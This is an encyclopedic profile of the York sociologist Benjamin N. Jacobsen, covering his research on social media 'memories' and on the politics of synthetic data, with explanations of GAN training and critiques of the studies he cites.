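# Benjamin N. Jacobsen, sociologist of algorithms and data

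## Education, posts and main publications

Benjamin N. Jacobsen is a lecturer in sociology at the University of York, in England. He studies how algorithms affect memory, images and ideas of fairness. His early work dealt with the social media features that bring back a user's old posts as "memories". He then turned to synthetic data, which one algorithm generates to train another. Since January 2026 he has led SYNDATA, a five-year project on the ethics of synthetic data funded by a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

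Other researchers read Jacobsen mainly for his work on synthetic data, in good part because he wrote about it early. When *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* (Jacobsen, 2023) appeared, engineers were already using such data in facial recognition, driverless cars, medical imaging and fraud detection, but social scientists had written very little about it. A year later, he named one other scholar, James Steinhoff, whose critical work on the topic dated from 2022. The 2023 article gave later writers an early account of what synthetic data might offer and to whom. *Generating reality and silencing debate* (Helm, Lipp and Pujadas, 2024) builds on it. *The overlooked politics of synthetic data performance metrics* (Ravn, 2024) cites it for the view, common among proponents, that developers can now manufacture their training material instead of collecting it from real people.

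### From literature to sociology

Jacobsen read English literature at York from 2013 to 2016 and stayed for an MA in Society, Culture and Globalization (2016 to 2017). He then began a doctorate in York's sociology department under David Beer and Daryl Martin. In his thesis, *'You Have a New Memory'* (2020), he asks what it means to remember with algorithms. He defended it online on 18 December 2020 and passed with minor corrections, according to *Benjamin N. Jacobsen vart ph.d. í York* (2021), a notice on the Faroese research council's website, gransking.fo.

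Jacobsen then spent six months as an associate lecturer. In 2021 he moved to Durham University as a postdoctoral researcher on "Algorithmic Societies" (ALGOSOC), an ERC project under the geographer Louise Amoore. He had a literature degree and a sociology doctorate, but at Durham he worked in the geography department, which the 2023 article lists as his affiliation. He returned to York as a lecturer in September 2023.

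After the move, he continued to collaborate with the Durham project as a visiting fellow. In May 2024, by then at York, he published *A world model*, an article on the political logic of generative AI, with Amoore, Alexander Campolo and Ludovico Rella. His University of York profile lists him as a member of the editorial board of *The Sociological Review*. He is also an associate of the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which Amoore directs from Durham and where Beer leads the work on data.

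### David Beer and Louise Amoore

Beer is a professor of sociology at York who wrote his doctorate on digital music cultures. He has since studied data, measurement and algorithms as forms of power, in books including *Metric Power* (2016) and *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023), both listed in the University of York's *Professor David Beer*. Jacobsen shares his interest in what happens when software classifies and ranks things that people used to sort for themselves. He also takes from Beer the phrase "the social power of algorithms" and an attention to technologies that always seem about to arrive but never quite do.

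Amoore is a professor of human geography at Durham who studied borders and state security before turning to machine learning. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Louise Amoore*, her book *The Politics of Possibility* (2013) traces how security agencies moved from calculating statistical probabilities to acting on possibilities that algorithms pick out. *Cloud Ethics* (2020) matters more for Jacobsen. In it, Amoore argues that an algorithm already draws lines between normal and abnormal, or good and bad, as it learns from people's attributes (their age, their movements, the shape of their faces), so ethics is not a set of rules for people to apply to it from outside.

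Jacobsen calls such questions "ethicopolitical" because they are about both right and wrong and who holds power. He spends little time on whether a company uses an algorithm ethically and a good deal on what idea of a good or fair outcome the algorithm helps to produce. An early paper, *Regimes of recognition on algorithmic media* (Jacobsen, 2021), borrows the notion in its title from Amoore and applies it to how social media platforms decide who gets seen.

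### What a sociologist of algorithms does

As a sociologist, Jacobsen studies how algorithms fit into social life, rather than how well they perform, which is the usual concern of computer scientists. His research asks who builds an algorithm, what they expect of it, what categories it sorts people into and how those people live with the results. He draws on interviews, company documents, technical papers and social theory.

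For the thesis he drew on 26 interviews and four focus groups, and he examined the memory apps and features, including the language companies use to sell them. His later work also uses interviews, but on a much smaller scale. *The Logic of the Synthetic Supplement in Algorithmic Societies* (2024) opens with a conversation Jacobsen had in June 2022 with two data scientists at an American technology company. He asked what they do when they lack the data to train a model. One of them replied with a question: if a group is too small in the data, why not make more of that group? Jacobsen treats the reply as evidence of an assumption that adding data is a harmless way to repair a dataset, and the rest of the article critiques that assumption.

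He reads technical papers in a similar way, perhaps partly because of his literature degree. Beer and Jacobsen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, conceptions of distillation and the reframing of reasoning*, closely read the research paper that accompanied the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They trace the concept of distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) through the paper and ask how it changes what people in the industry mean by "reasoning". He and the Durham group had published an article on this way of reading computer science in 2023.

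Jacobsen uses company documents as a record of what is for sale. *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference* (2025) examines a catalogue from Datagen, an Israeli firm that closed in 2024. Its customers could create artificial people for training data by choosing attributes ranging from eyebrows and glasses to ethnicity.

He interprets all this through social theory. The 2024 article, for instance, draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that the need for a supplement reveals that something was missing, and that adding it changes what was there. This implies that generated data will alter a dataset as well as enlarge it, a claim that readers can check against cases even if they find Derrida unpersuasive.

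Close reading and a few interviews can show what engineers hope for and take for granted, but they cannot establish how often synthetic data make a model fairer, or by how much. Jacobsen relies on computer scientists for evidence about performance and generally accepts their results. For example, he cites work by Mohamed Akrout and colleagues in which synthetic images made a classifier of skin diseases more accurate. But he disputes the idea that such improvements settle the ethical problem.

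### Training data, generative models and synthetic data

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. To let a phone's photo album search for dogs, engineers gave a model a great many pictures, some labelled "dog", instead of writing a rule for what a dog looks like. A training procedure then adjusted the model's internal settings until its answers mostly matched the labels. If those pictures included ten thousand Labradors and six otterhounds, a rare breed, the album will probably find Labradors reliably but miss a fair number of otterhounds. Computer scientists call this problem "class imbalance", and it is more serious when the rare examples are people with a particular skin colour or patients with a particular disease.

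A generative model also learns from examples, but it produces new data that resemble them. In 2023 Jacobsen focused on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It consists of two neural networks, which are layered mathematical models with adjustable settings. The first, the generator, turns random noise into a picture. The second, the discriminator, estimates how likely a picture is to have come from the real collection rather than the generator. Training uses that estimate to adjust the generator's settings slightly, and the cycle repeats many times. The pictures improve until the discriminator can hardly distinguish them from real ones. By 2024 Jacobsen also counted among the relevant techniques large language models, which generate text, and diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step.

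Jacobsen uses "synthetic data" to mean data that algorithms generate to train other algorithms. If engineers use a generative model to produce five thousand pictures of otterhounds and add them to another model's training data, those pictures are synthetic data. A picture someone makes with the same model to amuse a friend is not, because it isn't meant for training. His writing on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images and videos of people, is a separate line of work because deepfakes are made for people to look at. That work begins with *The tensions of deepfakes*, which he wrote with Simpson.

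Ravn, following other authors, uses the term more loosely, for any artificially produced data that serve a data science task. This would include an artificial patient register that statisticians analyse in place of a confidential one. Jacobsen is flexible about technique and includes data from three-dimensional computer graphics and older statistical methods, as long as the data are used for training.

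Jacobsen distinguishes two things that developers want from synthetic data. One is a convincing single item, such as an artificial scan of a liver lesion that looks real. The other is a whole table of records, say of invented insurance customers, that reproduces the overall patterns of the real table. In both cases, developers try to come as close as possible to the original data without copying them. Jacobsen doubts that they always manage this, and he points to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who got image generators to reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly.

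Jacobsen also insists that synthetic data usually depends on real data. A model that generates five thousand pictures of otterhounds first had to learn what an otterhound looks like from photographs of real dogs. If it learned from only six photographs, the new pictures may repeat whatever was peculiar about those six.

### Main publications

His publications are mostly about memory up to 2022 and mostly about machine learning from 2023. His work on the two subjects overlapped, since he had interviewed the two data scientists by the middle of 2022, while articles from his memory research were still coming out.

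| Year | Work | Published by or in | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Algorithms and the narration of past selves* | *Information, Communication & Society* | Memory and life stories |
| 2020 | *Sculpting digital voids* | *Convergence* | Forgetting on Facebook |
| 2021 | *Social Media and the Automatic Production of Memory* (with Beer) | Bristol University Press | How platforms classify and rank the past |
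| 2021 | *Quantified nostalgia* (with Beer) | *Social Media + Society* | Metrics and memory |
| 2021 | *Regimes of recognition on algorithmic media* | *New Media & Society* | Who becomes visible on platforms |
| 2022 | *When is the right time to remember?* | *New Media & Society* | The timing of resurfaced posts |
| 2022 | *'You can't delete a memory'* | *Sociological Research Online* | How users manage their past data |
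| 2023 | *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* | *Big Data & Society* | Synthetic data and risk |
| 2023 | *Machine learning, meaning making* (with Amoore, Campolo and Rella) | *Big Data & Society* | Reading computer science papers |
| 2023 | *The tensions of deepfakes* (with Jill Simpson) | *Information, Communication & Society* | Fabricated images |
| 2024 | *The Logic of the Synthetic Supplement in Algorithmic Societies* | *Theory, Culture & Society* | Filling gaps in data |
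| 2024 | *A world model* (with Amoore, Campolo and Rella) | *Political Geography* | The politics of generative AI |
| 2024 | *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability* | *European Journal of Cultural Studies* | Detecting fabricated images |
| 2025 | *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference* | *Theory, Culture & Society* | Fairness and difference |
| 2026 | *Artificial intelligence, conceptions of distillation and the reframing of reasoning* (with Beer) | *Big Data & Society* (in press in April 2026) | Distillation and "reasoning" |

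Some of these dates differ between catalogues because journals often publish articles online well before assigning them to an issue. The article on regimes of recognition came out in 2021, but it appears under 2023, the year of the printed issue, in *Items where authors include "Jacobsen, Benjamin"* (2026), a list from White Rose Research Online, the repository that York uses. The later date makes the article seem to follow his turn to synthetic data, although it belongs to his earlier research on social media.

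The correct title of Jacobsen's book with Beer is *Social media and the automatic production of memory* (Jacobsen and Beer, 2021). Beer's York profile and the French national library's record both have "Automatic", but Jacobsen's York profile has "Automated".

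## Research on social media and memory, 2017 to 2022

By 2018, when Jacobsen was collecting material for his doctorate, Facebook, Apple and Snapchat all had features that brought back users' old posts or photographs as "memories". Timehop, a separate app from 2011, gathered a user's old posts from several platforms. Facebook's feature matters most to the argument Jacobsen made with Beer, because Facebook staff had publicly described how they chose which memories to show.

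### How Facebook selects a memory

Facebook launched the feature in March 2015 as On This Day and later renamed it Memories. It shows users what they posted on the same date in earlier years. After one year, about 60 million people a day were visiting its page and 155 million had signed up for notifications, according to Business Insider's *How Facebook decides which memories to show you* (2016).

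In *Engineering for nostalgia* (2016), Facebook described how it chooses old posts to show users again. Automatic filters first remove posts that involve ex-partners or people the user has blocked, along with anything the user has dismissed before. Users can also list people and dates they want left out. A machine-learning model then ranks the remaining posts by how likely the user is to want to see them. It uses what the user has shared or dismissed, the user's age and country, the type of post and its age in years. It also uses labels from an image-recognition system that can distinguish subjects such as cats and ski slopes. The highest-ranked posts appear in News Feed, the stream of posts on the user's home screen. The model keeps learning from how people respond to these memories, and someone who dismisses many of them will get fewer.

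Notifications, by contrast, prompt the user to open a page that shows everything from that date except the people and dates the user has excluded.

In *Facebook memories*, Artie Konrad (2017), a user experience researcher at Facebook, explained how the company decided which subjects to favour. He reported that people who came to the company's lab wanted reminders of "fun, interesting, and important" moments. He had them sort their own memories into themes such as family, vacation and achievement. He then surveyed users who had just seen a memory, asking them to pick its theme and rate how much they had enjoyed it. Pictures of family did very well, especially those of children. He also analysed the wording of anonymised posts and found that people were more likely to share memories containing the word "miss" and less likely to share memories about food. From this work he developed a "Taxonomy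 of Memory Themes", which Facebook began to use in its ranking.

Facebook named the kinds of signal in the model but not their weights, so an outsider can't work out why a particular post came up. In 2023 the company disclosed more about Feed, Stories, Reels and similar parts of its apps. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced the release of most of the signals behind Feed ranking, with an indication of how often the company used each. Jacobsen and Beer, writing in 2021, had only the earlier explanations.

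In an invented example, a woman called Maria posts a photograph of her small nephew on a beach on 12 August 2013, with a caption saying that she misses him. On the same date in 2015 she posts a picture of her lunch. On 12 August 2017 both posts are candidates to be shown to her again, and no filter excludes either. The image-recognition system labels the first "beach" and "child" and the second "food". Maria has shared family memories before, so the model ranks the photograph of her nephew well above the one of her lunch, and Facebook puts it in her News Feed with an invitation to share. If she shares it, she will probably see more family pictures in future. But the photograph also shows Maria's ex-husband holding the boy's hand, and the filter for ex-partners missed him because nobody had tagged him. Business Insider reported a very similar real case, in which an ex whom a user had explicitly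 blocked appeared in an untagged picture.

### The doctoral thesis

To find out how far algorithms affect how people remember, Jacobsen first examined 15 memory apps and features in late 2018, using some of them and reading their privacy policies. He then interviewed 26 people, whom he found by searching Twitter every day from January to March 2019 for mentions of the app Timehop. Later that year he held four focus groups with another 22 people, eight from local community groups (most of them retired) and 14 recruited through a university. He also interviewed Timehop's co-founder, Benny Wong, and opened the app every day for a year.

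Jacobsen based his conclusion on two ideas. He took the first, the "eventfulness" of algorithms, from the media scholar Taina Bucher. On this view, an algorithm matters through what it does for a particular person at a particular moment, so researchers should study those encounters instead of studying the code in isolation. Maria's photograph, for example, sat on Facebook's servers for four years without affecting her and began to matter only on the morning it reappeared.

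The second idea concerns the behaviour of Timehop users, who rarely went looking for a particular memory. They opened the app expecting it to surprise them, and in that sense put themselves where an algorithm would remind them. One interviewee, Nicole (all the names are pseudonyms), even bore in mind when deciding what to record that it would come up in Timehop a year later. Jacobsen calls the overall change a shift "from remembering to resurfacing", in which people search for their past less and react more to whatever the software brings up.

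His evidence is strongest on what people did, or wanted to do, after seeing a memory. Oliver had forgotten a dinner by visiting Icelandic chefs until Timehop showed him his old check-in, and he then wanted to book a table if they came back. Miriam and a friend would repeat an outing for noodles from years before. The evidence about memory itself is harder to interpret. Diana, who had watched the same yearly cycle several times, felt that it had given her a "glossier past". Raymond remembered graffiti that kept appearing over a couple of months, but Timehop showed only the day he photographed it. These are thoughtful accounts of how remembering feels, but Jacobsen did not test what anyone could recall. Single interviews also don't show a change over time, so he would have needed to follow the same people for longer, or to compare them with people who did not use such features.

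### The book with Beer

In their short 2021 book, Jacobsen and Beer turned from users to the platform. They describe two steps in how it produces a "memory". Classification, which they call the partition of the memorable, sorts past posts into types and leaves some out. Ranking, or the promotion of the memorable, then gives the remaining posts different chances of being seen. For the first step they rely on Konrad's account of his taxonomy, and for the second on further research published by Facebook. They argue that both steps favour whatever keeps people active on the platform. In *As social media classify and rank our memories* (2021), Beer and Jacobsen say more bluntly that the process excludes memories that are not of the "right type".

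The company documents are good evidence that Facebook sorted and ranked memories in roughly this way, but weaker evidence that it imposed its own idea of a memory on users. The themes came from people sorting their own memories, and Konrad checked them against what people said they enjoyed. He also said that Facebook filtered out unpleasant memories because people in his studies did not want to see them again. This filtering narrows the past that users see, but many of them seem to have wanted it.

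Jacobsen and Beer's claim about the commercial motive behind Facebook's memories is better supported than some of their evidence suggests. Matt Bluemink's *Book Review* (2021) for the LSE Review of Books quotes a participant who thought Facebook showed them memories to get them to use Facebook, and Bluemink takes the interviews as support for the book's thesis. A user's suspicion is weak evidence of a company's aims. Tony Liu, the Facebook product manager, is a better source. He told Business Insider that the number of people sharing these memories had risen exponentially. His team used that number as one of its measures of success.

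The book's last main chapter, on how people received these memories, draws more on the interviews. Jacobsen and Beer describe four tensions: participants felt that platforms were steering their attention, that the selections did not fit them, that algorithms selected trivial things as memorable, and that the process was invasive. Some thought they hadn't used a platform enough for it to identify what would be a good memory for them.

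The two previous chapters are about Facebook's ranking, but Jacobsen found the interviewees for this one by looking for Timehop users. Timehop aimed to show everything from a given date. Wong told him that nobody can know at the time which coffee with a friend will matter later. A complaint about Timehop is therefore poor evidence of how Facebook's ranking affects people, although many interviewees also talked about Facebook. Jacobsen and Beer acknowledge that different features will affect people differently, and they offer the chapter as a starting point for other research.

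Bluemink praised the book for combining theory with original interviews. Ngai Keung Chan, in a 2022 review of Jacobsen and Beer for the *International Journal of Communication*, called the framework timely and the introduction accessible, but wanted a closer comparison of features and more about economic incentives and history. Chan pointed to work by Lee Humphreys suggesting that the Associated Press's *Today in History* may have had economic motives similar to Facebook's. This criticism seems fair. If publishers had long used anniversaries to draw an audience, Facebook added the ability to do so with events from each person's private life.

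### Stories, counts, timing and tactics

Jacobsen's earliest article on the subject, *Algorithms and the narration of past selves* (2020), is about Apple Memories, which groups the photographs on an iPhone into titled slideshows. He calls this "algorithmic emplotment", after the term in narrative theory for arranging events into a plot. He argues that the software turns people's experiences into coherent, frictionless stories. He based this on an analysis of the feature, without interviews. In *Sculpting digital voids*, also from 2020, he similarly argues that Facebook favours happy memories and so leaves gaps around the others.

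Users shape these stories more than "frictionless" suggests. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Montage, Memories, Machine*, points out that they can replace Apple's default selection with their own, though algorithms still make the connections between images. Jacobsen's interviews also complicate his earlier claim. In *'You Can't Delete a Memory'* (Jacobsen, 2022), he reports that memories often arrived as fragments with no context. Keith, one of the interviewees, would go back through Facebook and check whom he had tagged to work out what he had been doing that day. Jacobsen calls this "linking". The user, rather than the software, often had to supply the story.

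Linking is one of three "tactics" in that article. Jacobsen borrows the word from the French thinker Michel de Certeau for the ways people manoeuvre within spaces that institutions have set up. Another tactic is deleting, as when Oliver removed an old post because he no longer held the opinion in it. Charlie kept pictures from past relationships, although his girlfriend objected, because deleting them felt like erasing the memories themselves. Other participants delayed. Diana would tap quickly past a painful memory, thinking she might reread it next year. In Maria's position, some participants would have deleted the beach photograph and others would have scrolled on.

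Grieving people can react very differently to reminders of the past. One interviewee's friend stopped using Timehop after his girlfriend died because the pictures were too hard to see. A widow told Business Insider in 2016 that Facebook's reminders of her husband made her cry at first, but that she came to value them.

In *Quantified nostalgia* (2021), Jacobsen and Beer used the same interviews and focus groups to examine how numbers affect memories. Two students in one group said that getting few likes for a post about a wonderful day could spoil a person's later memory of it. This is plausible, but the students were mostly discussing what likes might do, so the exchange does not establish the effect. The article also covers Timehop's "Streak", a count of the consecutive days on which someone has opened the app. Jacobsen and Beer suggest that it encourages people to keep returning to their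 past, partly out of a sense of competition.

*When is the right time to remember?* (Jacobsen, 2022) has some of his best evidence. It starts from Bucher's term "kairologic", from the Greek *kairos*, the opportune moment. Social media feeds once put the newest posts first. Bucher argues that an algorithm now estimates the right thing to show each person and the right time to show it. Jacobsen applies this to memories and asks who decides when the right time is.

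A Timehop engineer told Jacobsen that the team had tried intervals such as six months before settling on a year. The engineer said that after six months so much had changed that people could not place themselves in the old post, while after a year life was similar enough for the differences to stand out. Among users, Sarah said that getting a memory back on the same day made it feel "more momentous", and Quentin liked that even the weather was closer to what it had been. But Mary preferred Facebook's recaps of the previous month because recent events mattered more to her, and Emma could see no pattern in when Facebook showed her anything. When the timing seemed wrong, people became uncomfortably aware of the algorithm. Jacobsen argues that companies chose and tested this timing, however natural it may feel, though he accepts that platforms did not invent anniversaries.

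### What 48 participants can show

The book and the later memory articles all draw on the same interviews and focus groups with 48 people, so agreement among these publications is not independent confirmation. The 26 interviewees were also an unusual group, since all had mentioned Timehop on Twitter, 19 lived in the mainland United States, and 22 were under 40. Jacobsen says that the response rate was low and that he wanted a range of experiences rather than a representative sample. He stopped when new interviews no longer seemed to add much.

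A sample like this is good for finding reactions that a survey designer might not think to ask about, such as Charlie's reluctance to delete. It may understate people's discomfort, since those who disliked Timehop enough to abandon it were unlikely to tweet about it. It can't show how common any reaction is, and it gives little support to the broadest claims, such as Beer and Jacobsen's statement that automated memories "shape our very notions of the past". Researchers could test that by asking some people to switch off their memory features for several months and others to keep them on, then comparing what each group recalled about events that had and hadn't resurfaced. Facebook brought nearly 100 people into its lab and surveyed more, but its published results concerned what people enjoyed and shared.

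Later writers have mostly extended Jacobsen's ideas. *Algorithmically generated memories* (2024) starts from the unease he described but notes that other users report joy. *Speak, memory*, a philosophical study of Facebook Memories, describes the feature as fixing people's self-expression by regularly confronting them with their digital past. In *The multiplicities of platformed remembering*, Smit, Jacobsen and Annabell (2024) see an opening for new research in the mismatch between what platforms call memories and what people experience as memories. They quote a Google executive who promotes generative AI for photographs as a way to "enhance your memories"; software can now alter pictures as well as select them. *In the void to re-member* (2026), an essay from the Institute of Network Cultures, continues the theme by comparing a screenshot on a hard drive to a stone kept in a drawer. These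 works do not establish how often resurfaced posts change what people remember.

### Recognition on Twitter

One of Jacobsen's articles from these years, *Regimes of recognition on algorithmic media*, is about Twitter's former image-cropping algorithm rather than memory. The algorithm was a saliency detector, which estimated the part of an image that would draw people's attention. If a tall photograph showed one person at the top and another at the bottom, the preview might include only one of them. Price (2021), in *Algorithmic image recognition and "what's important"*, a summary for a publishers' trade body, explains "regimes of recognition" as the tools and practices by which platforms decide who or what is recognisable.

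## Durham and the argument about synthetic data and risk, 2021 to 2024

Jacobsen's article on Twitter's cropping algorithm had similar concerns to ALGOSOC, the project he joined at Durham in 2021. Durham University's *Algorithmic Societies* lists three topics for the project: how machine learning changes who and what societies recognise, sorts people into groups by their attributes, and draws inferences about their future. A lender, for example, may judge an applicant's creditworthiness from patterns an algorithm found in the behaviour of strangers. In the view of Amoore's team, this creates an ethical relation between the applicant and those strangers.

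### Reading computer science papers

The team treated computer science papers as more than reports of results. *Machine learning, meaning making* (2023), which Jacobsen wrote with Amoore, Campolo and one other colleague, discusses three difficulties in reading them: what kind of text a paper or textbook is, whether an outsider can understand it, and whether a word such as "bias" means the same to a computer scientist as to a sociologist. The team responds by looking for the choices and borrowed ideas in a text instead of trying to settle on one correct meaning.

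One of their examples is dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Its inventors reported an error rate of 0.79% on a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary network. They said that a theory about the role of sex in evolution had partly inspired them. Amoore and colleagues see in dropout a picture of a desirable world in which algorithms benefit from noise and from not knowing things.

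Readers can check the borrowing from biology in the paper. The four authors also suggest that randomness soon starts to look like a way of handling social problems in general, but this claim is harder to check because they give no example of an official who reasoned that way.

In his own article, *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* (January 2023), Jacobsen analyses technical papers and company websites. He argues that companies present synthetic data as an almost limitless supply of varied and rare examples, which he calls "exposure to variability", and then present the algorithms trained on it as free of risk. He thinks the second claim is false, and that making it changes what people count as a risk.

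### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator in a GAN, which makes the samples, to a team of counterfeiters, and the discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones, to the police. The details are easier to follow in a study of liver lesions that Jacobsen discusses. Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018), in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, trained a separate GAN for each of three kinds of lesion. For metastases, which are tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere, each round of training went as follows:

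1. The discriminator scored 64 real pictures of metastases and a batch of generated ones, from 0 for certainly generated to 1 for certainly real.
2. The training procedure adjusted the discriminator's settings to raise the scores of real pictures and lower those of generated ones.
3. The procedure then adjusted the generator's settings in the direction that would have earned its pictures higher scores. The generator never received a real scan and learned about them only through the discriminator.

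The rounds continued for 70 passes through the training pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues express the contest as a single quantity. If D(x) is the score of a real picture and D(G(z)) is the score of a picture generated from random numbers z, then

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator scores every real scan at 0.9 and every generated one at 0.1, V is about −0.21, using natural logarithms. If real and generated scans become impossible to tell apart, the best the discriminator can do is score everything at 0.5, and V falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that the generator reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly.

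This result complicates the idea that GANs supply rare cases. A perfect GAN would generate rare cases only as often as they occur in its training data, so engineers who want more of them have to take extra steps. Frid-Adar and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each type of lesion and added equal numbers of each. An imperfect GAN can be worse still, because its generator may turn many different inputs into the same picture. Engineers then get more data with very little variety, a failure that Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario".

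### Exposure to variability

Jacobsen explains why engineers want variety by drawing on Orit Halpern, who has traced the idea of resilience through psychology, economics and computer science. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people suddenly bought toilet paper and face masks in bulk, and models trained on ordinary shopping, including Amazon's, began to go wrong. An executive at the technology company Pactera Edge told *MIT Technology Review* that models should also learn from "freak events" such as the Great Depression. Jacobsen takes this to mean that shocks are good for an algorithm as long as it is trained on them. When real shocks are scarce, companies can make artificial ones. Paul Newman, the founder of the driverless-car company Oxbotica, said in a 2021 talk that his company did not want to wait to see the "odd".

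Jacobsen's fullest example comes from Waymo, another driverless-car company. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model to imitate about 60 days of expert driving and found that it could still get stuck behind a parked car or hit it. The experts had not crashed, so the model had no crashes to learn from. The team therefore altered recorded paths by moving the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and the team kept them so that the model would learn to avoid doing either.

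Jacobsen is right that the team taught the model about the worst cases by inventing them. But they did it with random numbers and geometry, without a GAN or any other generative model. They could produce collisions missing from their data because they already knew where the road and the other cars were. A GAN trained only on the same recordings would have had no collisions to imitate. Jacobsen writes that synthetic data promise to fill in rare cases even when a dataset has none, but whether they can depends a great deal on the method.

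Training on the altered paths was also not enough. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated attempts to pass a parked car. The model trained on both ordinary and altered paths collided about half the time, much like the model trained only on ordinary ones. The rate fell to 10% when the team also penalised collisions and driving off the road, and stopped rewarding imitation of the expert in a random half of the training examples. The altered paths helped more when the car started out of position on a curve, where the model trained with them recovered at the lower speeds and the model trained without them never did.

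Jacobsen's medical example also needs some correction. Frid-Adar and colleagues wanted a classifier to tell apart three kinds of lesion. They had 182 images from one hospital: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels). Jacobsen says in a note that the classifier's accuracy was 78.6% with real data only and 85.7% after the team added synthetic lesions.

The percentages are correct, but the baseline is wrong. With the original images alone, the classifier got 57% right. Adding rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies of those images, which is standard practice, raised this by more than 21 percentage points to 78.6%. Adding the GAN images raised it by another seven points to 85.7%. The paper's abstract calls the two higher figures sensitivity, the share of each type of lesion that the classifier correctly identified. They are also its overall accuracy,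 because the researchers weighted the average sensitivity by the number of lesions of each type.

The seven-point gain amounts to 13 more lesions classified correctly, eight of them metastases, which are the most dangerous to miss. This is useful, but the number of cases is small. It is also the best result from six different amounts of synthetic data, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

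Jacobsen quotes this study's phrase "better separating power" and argues more broadly that synthetic data divide up the world in new ways. In the study, the phrase describes a diagram of how the classifier grouped the lesions. The categories already existed, and a radiologist had assigned each lesion to one of them with the help of a biopsy or later check-ups. The synthetic images helped the classifier put more lesions in the correct category. Jacobsen's claim is more convincing where no test like a biopsy can show which category is correct. Near the end of the article, he imagines a security agency with too few potential terrorists in its data. The agency could generate more, but someone would have to decide what a potential terrorist looks like.

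### Synthetic data as a technology of risk

Jacobsen bases his account of risk on a disagreement between two theorists. In *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about dangers such as nuclear accidents and toxins in food, which people have created but can no longer control or even perceive. Jacobsen finds this view too narrow and prefers that of the French theorist François Ewald, who wrote about insurance. Ewald argued that "nothing is a risk in itself" and that anything can become one, depending on how people analyse the danger. An insurer, for example, turns house fires into a risk by counting them and setting a premium.

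Jacobsen calls synthetic data a "technology of risk" because companies sell it as a way to reduce a danger that already exists, but by doing so they also define that danger. He identifies three ways they do this.

Some companies, such as Datagen, treat risk as a lack of variety in the data. If a facial recognition system fails on unusual faces, they offer to generate more of those faces, and the problem seems to go away. Jacobsen objects that this makes a question about power and who bears the harm look like a neutral matter of supply.

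Stephane Gentric, research manager at the multinational security company Idemia, said in 2021 that the company trained its facial recognition algorithms on client data, employees' biometrics and images from a GAN. The synthetic material could include fingerprints "that do not belong to anyone". Jacobsen argues that the finished system still affects real people, although using such fingerprints seems to wrong no one. His argument is good, and it would hold even if every generated fingerprint were wholly fictional, because a border guard could still use the system to stop a real traveller.

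Other companies place risk entirely in the training data. Hazy, a London firm that sold synthetic financial data, said it had started from the idea that "with no real data there is no real risk". Another London firm, Synthesized, advertised ten times the performance and "0 risks". On this view, fixing the data fixes the algorithm. Jacobsen cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's design can also make it biased. He could have made the same point with the Waymo study, where a model trained with the same altered paths hit the parked car half the time or one time in ten, depending on what its designers rewarded and penalised.

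Jacobsen concludes that risk is "the unavoidable structural condition" of machine learning. In one sense this is clearly true, since even the best liver classifier missed 12 of the 64 metastases. But it is hard to reconcile with Ewald's claim that nothing is a risk in itself, which implies that risk cannot be built into every algorithm. Jacobsen could resolve this by separating danger from risk, as Ewald's wording allows, and saying that algorithms will always be able to harm people, whatever their makers choose to count as a risk.

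The conclusion also gives no quantities. A hospital choosing between two classifiers already knows that neither is perfect, and wants to know which one misses fewer cancers.

### Slogans and privacy leakage

Jacobsen's evidence for the belief in risk-free data comes mostly from a few company websites and the interview with Gentric. He admits that the slogans are promotion and says he is not surveying the industry, but he takes them as signs of a wider way of thinking, for which they are weak evidence. Just after its line about "no real risk", Hazy said that it had worked to make its data "differentially private". Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. A company that thought synthetic data carried no risk would have little reason to add it. Jacobsen quotes Hazy's sentence but does not discuss this.

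Computer scientists have also long checked whether generative models copy their training data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues printed some of their GAN's images next to the most similar training images to show that the model had not memorised the training set.

Susser and Seeman (2024), in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, explain why leakage is hard to rule out. Synthetic data have to preserve some information about the real data to be useful. Some datasets mix generated records with real ones, and even a fully synthetic dataset can expose people if the model has fitted its training examples too closely. Suppose a hospital's records include only one 97-year-old with a rare blood disease. If the synthetic version also contains a 97-year-old with that disease in the same town, that record may reveal something about the real patient even though the rest of it is invented.

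The risk of disclosure varies with how much of the original data a synthetic dataset preserves. Susser and Seeman point to a scale from the UK's Office for National Statistics that runs from datasets keeping little more than the original's types of variables to "replicas" keeping many of the complex relationships between variables. A replica is more useful to a researcher but also more likely to disclose something. Wiehn (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, likewise reports doubts about whether a dataset can gain privacy without losing usefulness.

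This work strengthens Jacobsen's case against the slogan by giving a technical reason to think it false. It does less to show that many people believe the slogan. Susser and Seeman cite Jacobsen for the view that much of the enthusiasm for synthetic data comes from a belief that they pose no ethical or privacy risks, so they are using his reading of a few advertisements as evidence about enthusiasts in general. Interviews with the companies' customers, or with regulators, would be a better test of whether people hold that belief.

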